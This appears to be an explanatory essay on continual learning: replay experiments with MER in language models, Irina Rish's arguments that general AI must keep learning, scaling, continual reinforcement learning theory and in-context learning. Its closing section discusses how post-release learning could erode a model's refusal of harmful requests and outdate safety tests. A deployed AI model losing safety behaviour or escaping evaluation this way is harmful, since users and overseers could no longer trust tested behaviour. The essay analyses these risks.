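Replay had a larger effect than interpolation, but interpolation helped at every model size and added almost no overhead. With 25% replay, interpolation lowered the loss by about 2% in the two smallest models and by 16% in the largest. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that interpolation helps larger models more.

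It is less clear that gradient alignment is the cause. Keeping only a tenth of the weights' movement over each 500 batches also slows their drift, which could reduce forgetting by itself, and the researchers did not test a smaller learning rate as a control. But slower drift would not obviously explain why the models also learned most new languages better with interpolation.

The researchers also compared using extra computation for replay with using it for a larger model. A little replay is clearly worthwhile. The 560M model with 25% replay ended with a lower loss than the 1B model without replay, although it used less computation per new token and would need less to run after training.

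Going from 25% to 50% replay takes 1.5 times as much computation, about the same as making the model 1.5 times larger. A power law drawn through the 1B and 6B results with 25% replay predicts a loss of about 1.90 for a model 1.5 times the size of the 1B model. The 1B model with 50% replay had a higher loss, 2.08. The researchers likewise conclude, from curves fitted to all four sizes, that large models gain more from added parameters than from a high replay rate. Between the smaller sizes, though, the same calculation shows a larger gain from more replay, so the conclusion depends heavily on the 6B model.

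The researchers define forgetting as the rise in a language's loss above its earlier best, and report that MER with 50% replay led to the least forgetting at every model size. Their loss tables do not support this for the 6B model. Without replay, its loss on English rose from 1.90 just after the English stage to 2.00 after the German stage. With MER at 50% replay, it rose from 0.90 to 1.05. The loss on French rose by 0.20 without replay and by 0.15 with MER, so the total rise across the two languages was the same. MER's advantage at this size therefore came from lower losses right after each stage, and the whole gap on English existed before the French training began. According to the printed algorithm, the replay store held only English text during the English stage, so replay only repeated some of that text. The researchers do not explain why this would halve the loss. The tables do show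 less forgetting with MER in the 560M model, whose English loss rose by 0.90 without replay and by 0.55 with MER at 50% replay.

The researchers also trained the 1B model on Arabic and Japanese after German. Most methods forgot more with five languages than with three, but MER with 50% replay had a negative forgetting score. They take this to mean that later training may have improved the model's performance on the earlier languages. But their printed formula has the opposite sign from their description, so it would give a negative score when the loss rises.

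Finally, they tested the models on three English question sets, which cover everyday situations (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and biomedical research (PubMedQA). Several of the averages in the paper do not match the individual scores. For example, the paper reports an average of 72.6% for the 6B model trained on mixed data, but its three scores average 76.0%. MER with 50% replay averaged 77.1%, so it led by about one point rather than four or five. Replaying that much text doubles the number of tokens the model processes, which might account for that lead.

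With 50% replay and no interpolation, the 6B model averaged only 72.9%, mainly because of one low score of 64.9% on PubMedQA. With 25% replay, which had no such outlier, interpolation raised the average from 75.6% to 76.8%. Interpolation made no clear difference to the 1B model, which at 50% replay scored 63.8% with it and 64.0% without it.

The researchers don't report how much results varied between runs, so gaps of a point or less are hard to judge. They point out that most of their tests used three languages in one fixed order, and that real training might involve many more stages and return to earlier material. They tried the longer sequence at only one model size. They also didn't directly measure how the models' factual knowledge changed during training.

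## Why Rish treats continual learning as central to general AI

In her December 2021 interview with Brain Inspired, Rish called continual learning "the ultimate test for anything that is called AGI" (artificial general intelligence). She has since given several reasons, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

### What she means by general

Rish thinks many debates about AGI go nowhere because people never agree on a definition. She takes "general" literally, to mean a versatile system that can do more or less anything people can do. In an interview, she described this as continual learning and transfer learning pushed to extremes. She also used a more common definition there, a system that performs all economically valuable tasks at least as well as a person.

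For Rish, continual learning includes cases where the learner could keep all the old data but retraining on it each time would be wasteful. Her examples were a robot that moves through unfamiliar places and a chatbot that adapts to its user's changing moods. She would accept a machine that forgets if it could relearn quickly, as she hopes she could with the much of her undergraduate material she has forgotten. Her work on MER led her to see the aim as maximising transfer to both past and future tasks, which includes preventing forgetting.

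Rish sees AGI as a means of extending what people can do, not as an end in itself, and takes "AI" to stand for "augmented intelligence." As a schoolgirl in Russia she competed in mathematics olympiads, and she became interested in AI because she wanted to know why her brain sometimes failed to solve a problem. She has said, half joking, that she needs AGI to keep up with the research literature.

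### The argument from capacity

Some researchers who favour scaling think that a very large model, trained once on enough text, images, video and other data, will effectively solve continual learning. Rish agreed for any fixed set of tasks. As the model and its training data grow, its capacity eventually matches the complexity of the tasks, and it can do all of them well. But she argued that if the stream of tasks keeps growing, the model may reach its limit and would then have to expand and keep learning.

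Capacity here means how much the trained model can represent, which depends on its size, its architecture and the information in its training data. Rish compared the problem to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies how few bits can describe a signal to a given accuracy. The corresponding aim for AI would be the agent with the least capacity that can still handle whatever tasks it will meet. She proposed studying "relative scaling laws", which would relate a model's capacity to the complexity of its tasks. Without such laws, nobody can say when a given model would reach the limit of what it can handle. Rish called it an open question whether such a limit exists, though she believed that models would have to keep evolving.

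The argument doesn't distinguish between the need for new knowledge and the need for new capacity. A model with plenty of spare capacity may still know nothing about a game that was missing from its training data, in which case it has to learn but doesn't have to grow. MER helps only with this kind of learning, because its network has a fixed size. Growth matters when new material no longer fits, which is why Rish and her co-workers developed an expanding dictionary before MER. In her 2021 interview with Davidson, Rish said that an algorithm should reuse what it knows, but should also detect when old and new data have nothing in common and expand the model if necessary.

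Rish prefers continual learning to repeated retraining partly because of cost. Even if both needs are real, a company could meet them without an agent that learns after its release, by training a larger model from scratch every few months on all the old and new data. In her keynote *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence* (2024), Rish used the example of Gato, a single model trained on a fixed mixture of text, images, games and other data. She saw no sense in repeating all that training just to add another game or language.

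She also wants systems to be autonomous. In her 2023 talk *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, she said that her research programme aims for systems that people don't have to "babysit" all the time. An agent that depends on its developers for every new skill doesn't meet that aim. This greatly strengthens the case for continual learning, but only for those who think a general system must be autonomous. Someone who would call a regularly replaced model general can accept everything Rish says about capacity and still reject her conclusion.

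### Her turn to scaling

Rish taught a course on continual learning in 2020 and 2021, then replaced it with one on neural scaling laws. These laws describe how a model's loss falls with more parameters, training data or training compute. The loss often follows a power law, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. If the loss is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of parameters, a model ten times larger has a loss about 21% lower. With an exponent of −0.2, the loss would be about 37% lower.

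In Brain Inspired, she used this idea to take a middle position between researchers who build knowledge of the brain into their models and those who simply make generic models larger. A brain-inspired design is worth having if it makes the line steeper, so that each increase in scale brings a bigger improvement. She said the new course was related to continual learning, which she was still trying to solve.

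By the 2024 keynote, Rish was more impressed by scale. Her lab had spent several years on networks that fail when the data change, such as a classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach because it has learned to look at the background. She said larger models had "kind of solved" this problem. She quoted *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computation eventually work best. Yet in the same talk she called continual learning the most realistic and practical way to build a generalist agent.

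She explained this with an analogy from linear algebra. In three-dimensional space, a learner that has found three independent directions can reach any point by combining them and never needs a fourth. Rish hoped that the world could similarly be approximated with a finite number of elementary skills or procedures. An agent that had learned them all could recombine them to handle tasks it had never seen.

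This fits awkwardly with what she said in 2021. If the basic skills are finite and an agent can hold them all, it eventually stops needing new ones. Continual learning would then be a good way to build general AI, but general AI would not have to keep doing it forever. The two positions are compatible if the skills are finite but too many for any one system to hold, or if facts keep changing after an agent has learned every skill. Rish offered the idea only as an analogy and did not discuss the conflict.

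Her lab also had a practical reason to care about continual learning. Many university groups had only a few of the processors that large models require, so she and her collaborators applied for time on US government supercomputers. In 2023 they helped build an open language model with 7 billion parameters, which by her account was state of the art for a week. They then decided they had done enough training from scratch and that open-source groups should continue training one another's models instead. This argument holds even if a large enough model never forgets anything, because training a new one from scratch is still expensive.

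Her later talks suggest that she has moved somewhat away from relying on scale alone. In the 2024 keynote, she said that "scale is not exactly everything you need", since whales and elephants may have larger networks than people do. She also pointed out that a brain is always active and changing, whereas a model like GPT has fixed weights and runs only when given input. In *AI & Scale* (2025), she considered whether AI might need to move beyond transformers, the design behind today's language models, to brain-inspired dynamical systems. She called a 2026 talk *Beyond Scaling: Toward Continual and Adaptive Intelligence*, and the website of her lab, CERC in Autonomous AI Lab, describes her current work as advancing "reliable, continually learning AI". She has kept the idea of weighing capacity against complexity throughout, and in 2024 she still called the relation between a model's capacity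 and the information in its data the ultimate trade-off to capture.

### A formal version from reinforcement learning

The most careful statement of these ideas is *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022), a review that Rish wrote with three co-authors. It began as a project in her course, *Continual Learning: Towards "Broad" AI*. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

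The review lists seven things a continual learner should do: learn online, acquire skills while solving tasks, work without being told which task it faces, learn step by step with no fixed training set, build on earlier skills, keep old abilities, and adapt quickly when something changes. Only one of these, keeping old abilities, is about forgetting, which fits Rish's view that forgetting is part of a larger problem.

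Khetarpal and colleagues then give an explanation of why forgetting happens that does not mention shared weights. An agent that cares about its whole future tries to maximise the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₖ is the reward k steps from now and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Many methods cut this sum off after H steps, at the end of an episode such as one round of a game. That does no harm if later episodes resemble the current one. If they don't, the agent improves at what it is doing now and ignores everything it will have to do later.

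Ordinary neural network training has the same flaw. The review treats it as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the negative of the loss and the network's outputs don't affect which examples come next. Each training step lowers the loss on current examples but leaves out all the later terms of the sum. If an old task will return, its future loss is among the omitted terms.

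One of the review's examples is a taxi-driving agent that meets different traffic in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening rush. If it optimises only for the current period, it may lose its skill at the others, even though they return every day. An agent that expects them to return will balance its updates according to how much of its future it will spend in each period.

How much the agent should protect its other skills depends on γ. The next H steps carry a share 1 − γᴴ of the total weight. Suppose the evening rush has 100 steps left. With γ = 0.99, those steps carry 63% of the weight, so the agent should concentrate on them. With γ = 0.999, they carry only about 10%, and most of the weight falls on later steps. Some forgetting is therefore reasonable, and the amount depends on what the agent expects to need. The review makes a similar point about people, who may play tennis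 badly as adults if they learned it young and haven't practised since.

This reasoning also points to a weakness in common tests of continual learning, including the digit benchmarks used for MER. These tests score a network on every old task, even though none of those tasks returned during training. Khetarpal and colleagues object that an agent guided only by its data has no evidence that old tasks will return, and so no reason to stay good at them. Methods like MER pass because their designers decided in advance that the past matters and built in replay. The tests measure how well a method carries out its designers' decision, but not whether an agent could work out for itself what is worth remembering.

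The rule works only as well as the agent can forecast. The review acknowledges that learning is impossible if the environment can change in any way, because nothing learned today would help predict what comes next. Researchers therefore assume some regularity, such as gradual changes or stable periods between changes. In 2022, the review called the field largely theoretical.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) formally defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. By this definition, a small, fixed set of tasks that an agent can master completely does not require continual learning, which is close to what Rish conceded in 2021. Her claim about general AI then amounts to the claim that the world is a setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

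### Do larger models stop forgetting?

If models forget less as they grow, methods such as MER become less important. Rish and her co-authors write in their review that agents might arguably overcome forgetting if they learn at a large enough scale. They cite GPT-3 as a similar case in language, but add that data and computation will not solve everything.

The evidence since then is mixed. Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that scale reduces forgetting, but according to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), this benefit disappears with longer training. Researchers have proved that adding parameters reduces forgetting in linear regression, but there was no such theory for practical neural networks. The 2025 paper's results suggest that the effect of scale depends on how much a network changes its internal features as it learns. In "lazy" training, these features hardly change. If some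 large networks forget less because their features barely change, some of that stability may come from learning fewer new features.

The 2025 tests of MER on language models offer some evidence that larger models forget less. Without replay, the largest model's loss on English rose far less than the 560M model's. However, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. It also reports that experimental continual learners are far smaller than commercial models, and that AI companies rely on workarounds.

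Networks can also lose plasticity, meaning that earlier training makes them worse at learning later tasks. This would be just as damaging to Rish's ideal agent as forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the problem is not universal and that two common techniques can greatly reduce it. These are layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Some researchers suspect that the abrupt task changes in benchmarks cause the problem, and that a network might stay plastic if its environment changed gradually.

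Simple remedies like these weaken the case for specialised algorithms more than they weaken Rish's main argument, because a large model that forgets nothing still has to learn whatever its training data left out. If ordinary training at scale turns out to do this reliably, continual learning will be easier but just as necessary.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further than Rish. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), they put forward a "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating the approximation. Rish left open whether a large model would ever reach a limit, but on this view every model does. Sutton, whose essay Rish quotes in favour of scaling, estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also considers catastrophic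 forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. Only a working system of about that size would show whether Sutton's confidence is justified.

### Learning without changing the weights

A language model can also learn a new task from instructions or examples in its context window, the text it can consider at one time. This is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, so the new task cannot overwrite anything stored in them. If a model can learn enough this way, it may never need to have its weights updated after release.

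Under both Rish's 2021 description of continual learning and the seven requirements in the 2022 review, a model's weights don't have to change. A frozen model with a good enough memory for past text could in principle meet them all. In-context learning therefore challenges methods like MER, which work by changing weights, more than it challenges her claim that a general system must keep learning.

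The review suggests why in-context learning might work well. It shows that an environment that changes over time can also be described as a fixed environment with a hidden part, which for the taxi agent might be the time of day. An agent that can infer the time from recent traffic can switch to the right behaviour without relearning anything. This helps more with situations the agent already knows how to handle than with skills it has never acquired.

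A context window also has limited capacity, so material that no longer fits is lost unless the system stores it elsewhere and retrieves it when needed. Larger windows and better storage would delay this problem, perhaps for a long time. Experiments will have to show how far they can replace training.

In-context learning and learning through weight updates may also work together. In the 2026 ICML talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented results on whether a model can target its weight updates better when it infers its current task more accurately from context. If it can, in-context learning would make continual training less likely to erase old knowledge.

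### The safety of systems that keep learning

Rish has said little about the specific risks of AI that keeps learning after release. In her 2023 talk at the FAR.AI event, she argued that researchers should develop safety and capabilities together. She described herself as more of a techno-optimist and summed up her position as "caution without fear". In 2024 she said that too much control over AI could be as dangerous as too little.

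In the 2023 talk, Rish said she thought current models, which lack constant internal activity like the brain's, are much less capable of doing things on their own, though she called this just an opinion. In 2024 she suggested that more brain-like dynamics might improve how AI systems represent knowledge and give them more agency. If she is right on both counts, the change she hopes will make AI more capable would also remove a current limit on what it does unprompted. She did not address this tension in her prepared remarks at either talk.

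A more immediate difficulty, according to Chan, is that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same, so widely deployed systems that keep learning would pose major challenges for them. A safety test measures a model's behaviour at the time of the test, and later updates may change that behaviour. What a model learned about refusing harmful requests is also stored in its weights, so new learning could erode it, just as it can erode the ability to use a language or play a game. Replay could include examples of safe behaviour, but the MER experiments did not test whether such behaviour survives.
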